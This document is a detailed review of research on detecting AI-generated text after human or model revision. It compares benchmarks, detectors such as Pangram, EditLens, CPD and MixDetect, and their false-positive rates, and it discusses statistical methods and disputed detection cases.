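In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test on their two sets of machine texts that people had revised, 300 with changed words and 300 with changed sentences. The texts were 50 to 250 words long. The revisers spent 280 hours on them, or about 28 minutes per version, and were told not to use a language model. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged as machine-written.

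| Detector | Human texts | Unrevised machine texts | Words revised | Sentences revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 2% | 73% | 72% | 50% |
| Ghostbuster | 10% | 61% | 70% | 44% |
| ChatGPT Detector | 4% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Radar | 31% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| Log-likelihood | 22% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| DetectGPT | 35% | 82% | 62% | 60% |

GPTZero is a commercial service, the next three are trained classifiers, and the last two rely on token probabilities. Changing words had little effect on most of them. Changing sentences lowered GPTZero's detection rate by about a third but left the ChatGPT Detector's unchanged. Radar's high rates are less impressive than they look because it also flagged 31% of human texts as machine-written. The generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the table is mainly useful for showing that the same revisions can affect one detector and not another.

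Recognising a revised draft as a separate category was harder. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Radar to sort texts into human, machine and mixed, its F1 was 0.43 and 0.51 on the two sets of machine drafts that people had revised, compared with about 0.80 or higher on texts that people had written and models had changed.

Those revisers had to make the text sound human, but many people who revise a machine draft just want to improve it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to this. GPT-4o wrote abstracts for 45 published computer science papers, working from extracts of each paper. Then 300 people with a computer science background each edited three abstracts, either GPT-4o's or the published ones. Three gave malformed responses, leaving 297 for the analysis. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three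 reviewers accepted an edited abstract picked at random. The editing software blocked copying to keep participants from using other AI tools.

Some participants knew whether a person or a model had written the abstracts they edited, and others did not. The researchers then ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on the edited machine abstracts. In both groups, it still flagged about four in five as machine-written. It stopped flagging 18% of the abstracts whose editors had not known the source, and 23% of those whose editors had. With 225 abstracts in each group, this difference is not statistically significant. If the abstracts are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a small difference in the opposite direction to a difference of about 12 percentage points.

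The amount of editing strongly predicted the result. The researchers measured it by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They suggest that knowing the source led people to edit more, which made the abstracts more human-like. But participants who knew the source changed slightly less on average (210 characters against 245, also not a significant difference), which doesn't support this explanation.

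Among participants who did not know the source, the amount of editing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 307 characters, larger than the average. Such a spread usually means that many people changed little and a few changed a great deal, so the abstracts Pangram still flagged may include many that people had barely edited. In this group, participants with doctorates edited machine abstracts more heavily than human ones, while those with lower degrees edited human abstracts more heavily.

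### People and models as editors

*Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine texts with expert edits, can be used to compare human and machine editors. It pairs each of 2,187 machine outputs, averaging 183 tokens, with a human-written text and an expert's edit, for a total of about 6,500 texts. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o also edited the machine outputs. According to Kirichenko's (2026) summary of the detection results in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, the experts' edits made machine text harder to detect, but detectors did not mistake the model-edited texts for human writing.

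The experts got this result with fewer changes than the models made. Their versions had an average edit distance of 131 from the machine output, compared with 141 for GPT-4o's and 171 for Llama's. (The unit is probably words or tokens, since the human texts were only 199 away, and two separately written texts of this length would differ by far more than 199 characters. The figures are therefore not comparable with Hazra and colleagues'.) A simple explanation is that a model replaces machine wording with more machine wording. In the formula above, the new tokens then score almost as high as the old ones, so even a large r has little effect.

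In *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) found that a baseline detector, Fast-DetectGPT, still identified machine drafts with high accuracy after people revised them. Five annotators each revised 50 drafts, changing more than half of the content while preserving the meaning. These were only about 6% of the altered drafts in the study, and language models and commercial rewriting tools altered the rest. Over all the altered drafts, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.63, with the commercial tools causing most of the failures.

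*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* gives separate figures for what are probably some of the same drafts. The drafts come from HART, a collection led by the same researcher, with the same four kinds of text and six generators. The table shows AUROC for telling human texts from machine drafts. The last row shows the paper's own detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD).

| Detector | Unrevised | Revised by people | Revised by models | Revised by a tool |
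|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| CPD | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Fast-DetectGPT did as well on drafts that people had revised as on unrevised ones, but much worse on drafts that models had revised. The comparison with the first column is rough because the other three columns include only passages of 300 to 500 tokens, and longer passages are usually easier to classify.

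Recall shows a similar split. With at most 5% of human texts wrongly flagged, Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of the drafts revised by people and 39% of those revised by models, while CPD caught 69% and 87%, respectively. The figures for people's revisions come from 101 drafts and only 91 human texts. The 5% limit therefore allows four false alarms, so a few unusual human texts could change the recall considerably.

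Several differences could explain why experts' edits weakened detection in *Beemo* while models' edits weakened it more here. One is the aim of the edits. Bao and colleagues told their models to vary the style or imitate a reference text, and the commercial tools are designed to make machine text pass as human. Model edits with another aim can make a draft easier to detect. In a third collection, where models reworked 6,000 machine drafts in several ways, CPD's recall rose from 66% on the originals to 99.9% after expansion, but fell to 45% after polishing.

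*Beemo*'s human editors were experts, while Bao and colleagues' five annotators were native speakers of Chinese, three with professional expertise in English and two with a background in computer science. *Beemo* includes drafts from small open models such as Gemma-2B, while Bao and colleagues used larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Beemo*'s texts were also shorter, so less evidence remains after the same proportion of changes. Because the two collections differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

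Even willing editors may leave much of a model's style in place. Kirichenko describes a 2026 experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 participants' edits moved the text about half a standard deviation towards their own style. But the edited text remained much closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote without help, and the texts became more alike in style. A writer could therefore feel that a revised draft sounds like them while a detector still flags it.

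### Wording and content

Revision may change a draft's wording but leave its content mostly unchanged. Bao and colleagues built their detector, Triospect, on this idea. A small language model restates the text in plain, concise language, which removes much of the original style. It also writes a version that keeps the style but replaces the subject. An existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, scores the original and both new versions, and a simple statistical model combines the three scores.

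On the altered drafts, this raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.85. Most of the improvement came from the plain restatement. On the full collection of altered and unaltered texts, the original and the restatement together scored 0.898, and adding the third version raised this only to 0.901. Bao and colleagues suggest that human texts contain more specific and vivid detail than machine texts, and that this difference remains after a model restates both.

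They also measured how much each kind of alteration changed the drafts. Across the different kinds, similarity of grammar to the original varied by 23% of its average, and similarity of meaning by only 6%. Similarity of meaning was stable partly because the annotators were told to preserve the meaning. These results don't show whether the method would still work if someone also changed the content, by correcting a draft's facts, adding their own examples or changing its argument.

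CPD looks for another kind of trace, the connection between each word and the text well before it. It computes the probability of every token twice with the same model, once using all the earlier text and once using only the previous token. The gain from the earlier text is

gain = log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a story has a character called Dr. Lindqvist. After "Dr.", a model given the whole story might assign the name a probability of 0.5, while a model given only "Dr." might assign it 0.001. The gain from the extra context is log 500, or about 6.2. For "York" after "New", the probability may be high either way, so the gain is close to zero. CPD subtracts the average gain expected under the model at each position from the actual gain, adds up the differences over the document and divides the sum by its expected standard deviation. Higher scores indicate a machine draft.

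*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* shows that two detectors, CPD and Fast-DetectGPT, respond to different things by labeling the same HART passages in two ways. The first labels passages by who wrote the draft, so a machine draft counts as machine text even after revision. CPD had an AUROC of 0.89 with these labels, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.70. The second labels passages by their final wording, so altered machine drafts count as human and AI-edited human drafts count as machine text. With these labels, CPD fell to 0.66 and Fast-DetectGPT rose to 0.76. When two detectors disagree about a revised text, one may therefore be reacting mainly to the source of the draft and the other to the source of the final wording.

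### Human drafts that a model has edited

Using a language model to edit a human draft creates a risk of false accusations. The same study followed 936 human drafts through three levels of editing by Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-72B. It compared every version with the same 936 machine texts, so any change in the results comes from the human drafts.

| Edit ratio | AUROC, CPD | Recall, CPD | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
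|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.935 | 79% | 0.47 |
| 20–40% | 0.881 | 69% | 0.34 |
| 40–60% | 0.823 | 58% | 0.29 |
| 60–80% | 0.777 | 52% | 0.25 |

As editing increased, the human drafts scored more like machine text. Keeping false alarms at 5% then requires a higher threshold, so the detector catches fewer machine texts, even though those texts have not changed. A teacher who kept the original threshold would instead flag more students who wrote their own drafts.

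Fast-DetectGPT's figures are below 0.5, so it usually gave the human drafts higher scores than the machine texts. Its figure was already slightly below 0.5 before any editing, so the decline isn't evidence that editing defeated a working detector. Much of the problem seems to come from which model generated the text. On a related test set, average log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.03 for text from GPT-OSS-20B but 0.78 for text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

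Altered machine drafts are hardest to distinguish from human drafts that a model has edited. On HART, CPD's AUROC for this comparison was 0.77 and Fast-DetectGPT's was 0.45. CPD detected 74% of the altered machine drafts when the human texts were unedited, but only 45% of the same drafts when a model had edited the human texts. Models and tools had altered most of these machine drafts, so the figures may differ for drafts that people revise. But in a class where most students polish their own essays with a model, a threshold based on unedited essays would flag too many of the polished ones.

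## Can the revised words be located, or only the amount of revision measured?

Suppose a model writes "The new policy significantly improved the overall quality of care for patients", and a person changes this to "The new rules clearly improved the overall standard of care for residents". The person has replaced four of the twelve words. Before researchers can train a program to find such changes, or check its answers, they must decide how the sentence should be labelled, and three simple conventions give different labels.

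| Convention | One word changed | Four words changed | Seven words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the original sentence | machine | machine | machine |
| Who wrote most of the present words | machine | machine | human |
| A third class for any mixture | collaborative | collaborative | collaborative |

Labelling by origin keeps the same label even if the person replaces all twelve words. The majority rule changes the label when the person replaces a seventh word, although that replacement may matter no more than the first. The third class, which Zeng and colleagues used for edited suggestions in CoAuthor, applies whether the person replaced one word or eleven.

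The convention also determines where the boundaries are. If the neighbouring sentences are untouched machine text, a "collaborative" label puts a boundary on each side of this sentence, while the other two conventions put none. Labelling each word separately gives M M H H M M M H M M M H, with five boundaries inside the sentence. Even these labels are debatable, because the person replaced "quality" with "standard" and so kept the model's idea.

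No accepted definition settles when a revised text counts as machine text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares three published definitions. One covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", so a human essay would count as machine text after a model corrected its commas. None of the three specifies how much a person must change before a model's output stops counting as machine text. Geng and Poibeau add that the definitions depend on how a text was produced, while a detector has only the finished text. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) likewise states that nobody can recover the exact editing process from the final version.

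### Measuring the amount of editing

One response is to estimate how much the whole text has been edited instead of labelling individual words. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model replacing every word in a human-written paragraph with a synonym. They argue that neither "human" nor "machine" is a correct label for any word in the result.

EditLens is a language model trained to predict how far a model's edits have moved a text from its human original. During training, the researchers have both versions and can calculate the correct answer. One of their two measures is

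change = 1 − cos(source, edited)

Here a separate program turns each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how similar the two lists are. The other measure compares short phrases. If 75% of the phrases in the edited text closely match some phrase in the source, the change is 0.25. It doesn't count deletions, because every phrase that remains still has a match in the source.

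To train EditLens, the researchers collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, using 303 instructions in all, and generate new ones on the same subjects. The training set contained 60,000 examples. EditLens scores a new document using only the finished text.

To check that the measures match human judgement, three people who read a lot of machine text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the one with more machine editing. Agreement among the three and the cosine measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, excluding cases in which a person called the pair a tie. The cosine measure is therefore a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for how edited a text seems to experienced readers.

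EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and fully machine-written with a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for GPTZero and 0.70 for Pangram. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with Pangram Labs, so they had a commercial interest in the result, although Pangram is also the company's product. EditLens also had the advantage of training on texts made in the same way as the test texts. Its macro-F1 was 0.87 on emails, which it had not trained on. Another research group later tested a smaller version of EditLens on the same emails and measured 0.67.

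EditLens's score rises with the amount of editing. On a separate collection of human texts that models had polished to different degrees, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with edit distance. Pangram's scores on that collection were nearly all close to 0 or 1. On texts edited with the writing assistant Grammarly, EditLens gave its lowest scores after the command "Fix any mistakes" and its highest after commands to summarise the text or make it more detailed.

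Ordinary detectors can also respond to the amount of editing even when they don't flag the text. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model edit human peer reviews at four levels, from minimum to maximum. They tested Binoculars, which relies on token probabilities, and their own method, Anchor, which compares a review with one that a model writes about the same paper. With thresholds meant to flag 0.1% of human reviews, each method flagged at most 2.5% of the reviews at each of the three lower levels. At the maximum level, Anchor flagged 61% and Binoculars 9%.

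Yu and colleagues also report that both methods ranked the reviews well by amount of editing, with scores of 0.90 for Anchor and 0.86 for Binoculars, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But a random order would average about 0.81 if the score is calculated by ranking the four versions of one review, with values from 0 to 3.

These experiments used human drafts edited by a model, but Thai and colleagues also applied EditLens to *Beemo*, a collection of machine texts edited by experts. The score fell after the human edit in 88.9% of documents, by an average of 0.33. EditLens had not been trained on such texts, so this is good evidence that the score also responds to human revision. This makes a single score ambiguous, because a middling value could come from a human draft that a model edited heavily or from a machine draft that a person revised. Many teachers would treat these cases very differently.

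### Separating the draft's author from its editor

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that the style of AI-edited text does not fall on a line between human and machine writing, which is where a single score places it. They had three models edit about 1,000 human documents under 31 instructions and measured 14 features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation.

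Fully machine-written texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly words are used. Editing human drafts made their vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered their entropy. Its largest effect was to reduce the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. That share had contributed little to recognising fully machine-written text.

The table shows AUROC for a simple classifier based on the 14 features, for EditLens, and for the average of their scores.

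| Comparison | Style features | EditLens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AI-edited and fully machine-written | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

EditLens is better at detecting whether a model edited a human draft, while the style features are better at detecting whether there was a human draft at all. Using both might therefore resolve some of the ambiguity in a single score. But Shan and colleagues didn't include machine drafts revised by people, so their results don't show which pattern such texts would follow.

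The detector RACE has a separate class for such drafts. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the creator, who supplies the content and its order, from the editor, who supplies the final wording. This gives four classes: human text, human text that a model polished, machine text, and machine text that someone altered to seem human.

To find traces of the creator, RACE uses Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how the parts of a text relate. A parser divides the text into units, usually clauses or phrases, and joins them into a tree. In "The shop closed because sales fell", the relation between the two clauses is Cause. Other relations include Contrast, Elaboration (adding detail) and Attribution (naming a source). In HART, the collection of altered drafts discussed earlier, Attribution and relations of time were unusually common in human texts, while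 Elaboration and Cause were unusually common in machine texts.

These habits partly survive editing. Li, Sheng and colleagues counted the relations in each text and scored the similarity of the counts, with 1 meaning identical proportions. The average similarity was 0.95 between machine drafts and their altered versions, and 0.84 between machine and human texts. But the similarities varied by about 0.1 from text to text, so the counts alone would be weak evidence about one document.

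RACE therefore combines the tree with a language model's representation of each unit. A neural network passes information between connected parts of the tree, using different rules for different relations, and classifies the text from the result at the top. The table shows the percentage of texts in each class that RACE identified correctly when at most 1% of other texts were wrongly assigned to that class. CoCo, the best earlier method on average, tracks people and things that recur from sentence to sentence.

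| Class | RACE | CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Human, polished by a model | 83.6 | 75.8 |
| Machine | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Machine, altered to seem human | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Average | 83.1 | 79.7 |

RACE's gains came from the two classes in which a model produced the final wording, but CoCo and two other earlier methods did better than RACE on altered machine drafts. Because people revised few of HART's drafts, even the 75% may not apply to human revision. When the researchers left one genre out of the training data, the average for that genre was 76% for scientific papers, 60% for essays, 44% for news and 31% for creative writing.

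*DETree* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes many more histories of writing and revision. Its training collection has 1,204 categories, such as human text polished by Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3 text polished by GPT-4o. DETree first learns a numerical representation of each text and measures how similar the categories are on average. It then arranges the categories in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches, and trains again so that distances between texts reflect distances in the tree. To classify a new text, it finds the most similar texts in a database of known examples.

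On HART, DETree distinguished human drafts from machine drafts with an AUROC of 0.992, however the drafts were later changed, compared with 0.711 for Fast-DetectGPT. DETree's database for this test came from HART, so it could compare each text with others from the same sources. On *Beemo*, which DETree had not trained on, its AUROC for machine texts without further model editing was 0.82, slightly below Binoculars' 0.84. Adding ten examples of each source from *Beemo* to the database did not raise DETree's score.

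DETree had particular trouble with machine drafts that people had revised. It could distinguish them from texts that began as human drafts, but not reliably from other texts that began as machine drafts. He et al. conclude that human editing varies a great deal but doesn't fundamentally change the character of the original. If that holds more widely, the origin of a revised draft is easier to detect than the revision.

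### Locating the words a model changed

In *MIXDETECT*, published in September 2026, Bao, Ren and colleagues try to identify which words changed. They use the same training texts as EditLens but keep the word-by-word differences between the human draft and the edited version. A program first matches the passages that are identical in both versions. Between those passages, it then pairs words with similar meanings in context, without changing their order.

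Each word in the edited text then falls into one of three groups. A kept word was already in the draft. A substituted word is paired with a different word in the draft, and its intensity is 1 minus the similarity of the two words. An inserted word isn't paired with any word in the draft and has an intensity of 1. Deleted words get no label.

MixDetect learns to predict two numbers for each word, the probability that a model changed it and the intensity of the change if so. For the whole text, these give

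magnitude = scope × intensity

where scope is the share of words changed, and intensity is averaged over the changed words only. Suppose a person writes "The trial was a big success", and a model changes it to "The trial was a major success overall". If "major" and "big" have a similarity of 0.8, "major" has an intensity of 0.2, while the inserted "overall" has 1. The scope is 2/7, or 0.29, the average intensity is 0.6, and the magnitude is 0.17.

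Different kinds of editing can have the same magnitude. If a model changes half the words in an essay with an average intensity of 0.2, the magnitude is 0.10. If it inserts a tenth of the essay and leaves the rest alone, the magnitude is also 0.10. EditLens might give the two essays similar scores, but an editor who wants to know which passages to check needs to tell them apart.

On AI-edited human drafts, MixDetect separated changed from unchanged words with an AUROC of 0.885. It used the original drafts only during training, so it needed only the finished text to score the words. The AUROC pools words from all the texts, so it partly reflects scoring words in heavily edited texts above those in lightly edited ones, which doesn't help a reader find the changes within a single document. Average precision, which is high when the top-ranked words are changed ones, was 0.84 for the pooled words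 but 0.68 when the researchers ranked the words in each text separately.

MixDetect was less successful at estimating how strongly a model had changed a word. Its predicted intensity averaged 0.59 for small substitutions, 0.73 for large ones and 0.82 for insertions, so the order was right. But for individual substituted words, the correlation between predicted and true intensity was only 0.38. A version that predicted one combined score per word located changes better, with an AUROC of 0.945, but could not separate scope from intensity.

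The two quantities are more informative for whole documents. When models were told to polish human texts more heavily, the predicted scope rose while the intensity stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the models changed more words rather than changing each one more strongly. Grammarly's commands to add detail had the largest effect on scope, and its paraphrasing command had a relatively large effect on intensity.

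The work described so far looks for words that a model changed in a human draft, but in a revised machine draft the words to find are those a person changed. Bao, Ren and colleagues tested whether the predicted magnitude falls when people revise machine text. They used *Beemo* and LAMP, a collection of machine-written passages edited by professional writers that also records which regions the writers changed. The main version of MixDetect, which was trained only on human and AI-edited texts, gave a lower score after human revision in 66.5% of *Beemo* pairs and 96.8% of LAMP pairs. A score that moved at random would fall in about half of the pairs.

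The EditLens score had fallen in 88.9% of *Beemo* documents, so MixDetect's more detailed predictions did not make it better at detecting revision there. On LAMP, the score fell more when human edits were larger. It also responded differently to human and AI revision. In 86 sets of argumentative essays, the average magnitude stayed at 0.011 when people revised their own drafts, but was 0.594 for AI-edited versions of the same drafts.

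The LAMP experiment also tested whether changes in word scores could locate revisions. Scores fell by an average of 0.31 inside the regions that writers had edited and by 0.11 outside them. The size of the fall separated edited from unchanged regions with an AUROC of 0.769. But calculating the fall requires both the machine draft and the revised text. An outside reader has only the revised text, and anyone with both could find every changed word with an ordinary file comparison. The result is evidence that MixDetect's scores respond to human revision in roughly the right places. It doesn't show that the scores of the revised text alone would locate the revisions, since a low score could belong to a word the reviser added or to a machine word that resembles human writing.

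### Finding a few human sentences in a machine draft

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2023) presents a method that needs only the revised text. The method assumes that a known model wrote most of the document and that a person edited a few sentences at unknown places. It first tests whether the document contains any edits, then lists the sentences most likely to have been edited.

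The program computes the perplexity of each sentence under a separate language model. It then calculates a p-value, the share of the generator's sentences of the same length that are at least as hard to predict. The generator's sentences should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while human sentences should tend to have small ones.

A few human sentences hardly change the average p-value of a long document, so the program uses higher criticism, a statistic that looks for an excess of small p-values. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

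HCⱼ = √n · ( j/n − p₍ⱼ₎ ) / √( (j/n) · (1 − j/n) )

for each position j in the smallest quarter of the list, where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest. The numerator compares the share of sentences with p-values this small, j/n, with the share that chance would produce, p₍ⱼ₎. The denominator adjusts for how much that share varies by chance. The test score is the largest HCⱼ.

For example, suppose the sixth-smallest p-value in a document of 50 sentences is 0.01. Then 12% of the sentences have p-values of 0.01 or less, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The formula gives √50 × 0.11 / 0.325, or about 2.4. At this length, only about 5% of unedited documents should score above 2.1. If no other position scored higher, the program would report edits and list the six sentences as suspects.

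In theory, higher criticism can detect scattered edits in long documents whenever any test could, if the sentences are independent and a few other assumptions hold. When a person has lightly edited a large share of the sentences, Kashtan and Kipnis suggest Fisher's method instead, which adds up evidence from all the p-values.

They tested the program by inserting sentences from real Wikipedia articles into articles that GPT-3.5 had written on the same subjects. It recognised the altered articles more accurately than either a trained classifier or a rule that used only the smallest p-value. In a related test, it could detect some documents of 50 sentences in which only 10% were human-written.

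A more realistic test used 18 biographies of authors that GPT-3.5 wrote, each 51 to 80 sentences long. An editor added, rephrased or removed whole sentences, changing between 10% and 29% of each biography. The table shows how many biographies the program flagged at the 5% level with each of two scoring models.

| Scoring model | Edited, flagged | Unedited, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
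| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

GPT-2 missed two-thirds of the edited biographies. Phi-2 found twice as many as GPT-2 did, but it also flagged three unedited ones, compared with about one expected at a 5% false-alarm rate. Every biography scored higher after editing than before with both models, but, as with LAMP, a reader without the original can't make that comparison.

These figures measure whether the program recognised an edited biography, not how many of the sentences it flagged had been changed by a person. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend checking the flagged sentences by hand or with another method. The program skips sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, and it cannot flag a deleted sentence, which has no p-value. It also needs many sentences from the model that wrote the draft, and an outside reader may be unable to identify that model. Smaller edits are probably harder to find than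 the whole-sentence changes in this test, because a sentence with four of its twelve words replaced keeps most of the model's predictable phrasing.

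## How far can a marked-up result be trusted for one document?

A marked-up result is a copy of a document in which a program has highlighted the passages it attributes to a language model. An editor or teacher who receives one knows, at best, how often the program was right on a set of test texts, and still has to decide how far to trust the highlighting in this document.

### False flags in a human text

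Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of the sentences that people write. In a fully human text of 200 sentences, it will flag four on average. If each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so almost every human text of this length would come back with some highlighting.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. Neighbouring sentences share an author, a subject and a style, so whatever caused an error in one may cause an error in the next. Methods that smooth scores or favour repeated labels can also spread an error to nearby sentences. The table shows the results if the program divides the same 200 sentences into blocks and has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each whole block.

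| Errors occur in | Average false flags | Chance of at least one | Average in texts that have any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 4 | 98% | 4 |
| Blocks of 10 | 4 | 33% | 12 |
| Blocks of 50 | 4 | 8% | 52 |
| The whole text | 4 | 2% | 200 |

When errors cluster, most human texts have no false flags, but a few have long passages wrongly highlighted. A long highlighted passage is stronger evidence of machine writing than a few scattered sentences if errors are independent, because ten false flags in a row would then almost never happen. But if errors come in blocks of ten sentences, each block of human writing has a 2% chance of being falsely highlighted. A reader with only one result can't tell whether the errors are independent or clustered.

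The way a service displays its results also affects how far they can be trusted. According to AcademicJobs, a careers website, Turnitin wrongly flags 4% of human sentences. If the errors were independent, a human essay of 50 sentences would have two false flags on average and an 87% chance of at least one. But Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a percentage when its estimate is below 20%, so scattered errors rarely produce a number that a teacher could use against a student. The same rule can hide real machine text, since nine machine sentences in that essay would make up only 18% of it.

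### Good results on unmixed texts

The best results for commercial detectors come from texts with a single author. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. Each passage was written by either a person or one of four models then at the frontier. The study compared how much machine text each detector caught under a "policy cap", a limit on the share of human texts it may wrongly flag. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% and still detected machine text well. It also worked on most passages of under 50 words, for which Jabarian and Imas consider the other two commercial services unsuitable.

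Later checks of Pangram used more human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (2026), Ruby tested 1,226 passages posted on the discussion site LessWrong before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to cause errors. Pangram marked none of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. According to Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), the company itself puts its false-accusation rate at 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000.

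Small tests can't confirm rates that low. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), both Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts without a mistake, but a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of doing so.

Differences between low false-positive rates matter because most essays in a class may be honest. Suppose that ten of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector catches nine of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the human essays, it wrongly accuses about five students, so roughly one accusation in three is false. At the rate found on the web pages, one in 10,000, it would wrongly accuse about one student for every ten such groups.

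These tests mostly use old writing, because it is hard to be sure that recent text is free of machine help. If people have since picked up habits from the models they use, the error rate for current writing could be higher. The calculation also assumes that every essay was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. An essay that a student drafted and a model polished fits neither category, and the low error rates don't cover it.

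### Commercial detectors on mixed texts

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, said in December 2026 that the detector's hardest cases are machine-written first drafts that people have changed. According to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*, he expects text written without AI to be rated 100% human, but said that a passage written entirely by a machine may not be rated 100% AI.

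The programmer Eric S. Raymond disputed a Pangram result suggesting that parts of one of his posts might be machine-written, though he said he had held a research conversation with the model Sol 6.2 before writing it. Spero suggested that bullet points in the document might have led Pangram to overestimate the machine-written share. Nobody can tell from the post alone whether some of Raymond's phrasing came from the conversation or the layout simply resembled machine text. A transcript of the conversation would help by showing whether any of the model's sentences reappear in the post.

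The training data may be one reason that revised machine drafts are hard for Pangram. Ronacher says the developers start with human texts, then have a model write new texts on the same topics and partly edit the originals. The mixed examples are therefore human drafts changed by a model rather than machine drafts changed by a person. Ronacher also says that people who use a model as a writing assistant often find their posts labelled 100% AI, even though the posts don't feel that way to them.

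In an independent comparison, Pangram did better on mixed texts than Spero's caution would suggest. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a June 2026 study of 160 academic papers in four groups of 40. The papers in one group combined human and machine sections, and in another the machine sections had also been rewritten. Pangram was right about 37 of the 40 papers in each of these two groups, the most consistent result of the four detectors.

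However, the study is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. NPR says that a person rewrote the machine text, but the researchers had a model rewrite it using a "humanising" prompt. They also counted an answer as right if the estimated machine share fell within the range of true shares for the whole group, which was about 32% to 63% for the combined papers. A program that answered 45% every time would have been marked right on all 80 papers.

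The average estimates are more informative. The combined papers were 46% machine text on average. Pangram's average estimate was also about 46%, Turnitin's was 34%, and Copyleaks's and GPTZero's were both a little above 20%. For papers that GPT-4o's research mode wrote entirely, Pangram's average estimate was 86% and GPTZero's was 14%.

Turnitin did less well on partly machine-written work in two other tests. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays to Turnitin, which flagged none of the fully human ones. But it may overstate minor use of a model and understate heavier use. AcademicJobs summarises a February 2026 test of 192 texts in which Turnitin and Originality.ai had trouble with mixed texts, and Originality.ai recognised almost none of them.

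All of these figures concern whether a document contains machine text, or how much, and not whether the highlighting is on the right sentences.

### When the same words get a different verdict

A highlight can also depend on what else the user submits. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram rated one section of about 300 words as 100% AI, but rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, both with high confidence. He could also split the flagged section into pieces that Pangram rated as human. deBoer says that no language model writes or edits anything he publishes.

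This is one writer's account, and one case doesn't give an error rate. But Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, found something similar in a few exploratory trials with Pangram. Unchanged sentences fell into segments with different labels from one version of a text to another. This is unsurprising if the program uses the surrounding text to judge a sentence, which usually improves accuracy. But the label then applies to the sentence in that particular context, so a user who reports a result should also report exactly what they submitted.

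Testing a document piece by piece also raises the chance of a false positive. A 5,000-word essay has about 17 sections of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written sections and the errors were independent, a critic who tested every section of a human-written essay would have a 16% chance of finding at least one that was flagged.

Formatting can change a verdict too. In an example Kirichenko gives from a study of 1,882 Russian documents, removing the emphasis markers left the text unchanged but changed where the software separated headings from prose. The verdict went from confidently machine to human under every model to which the test applied. Spero's explanation about bullet points is therefore at least plausible, although Kirichenko did not test Pangram.

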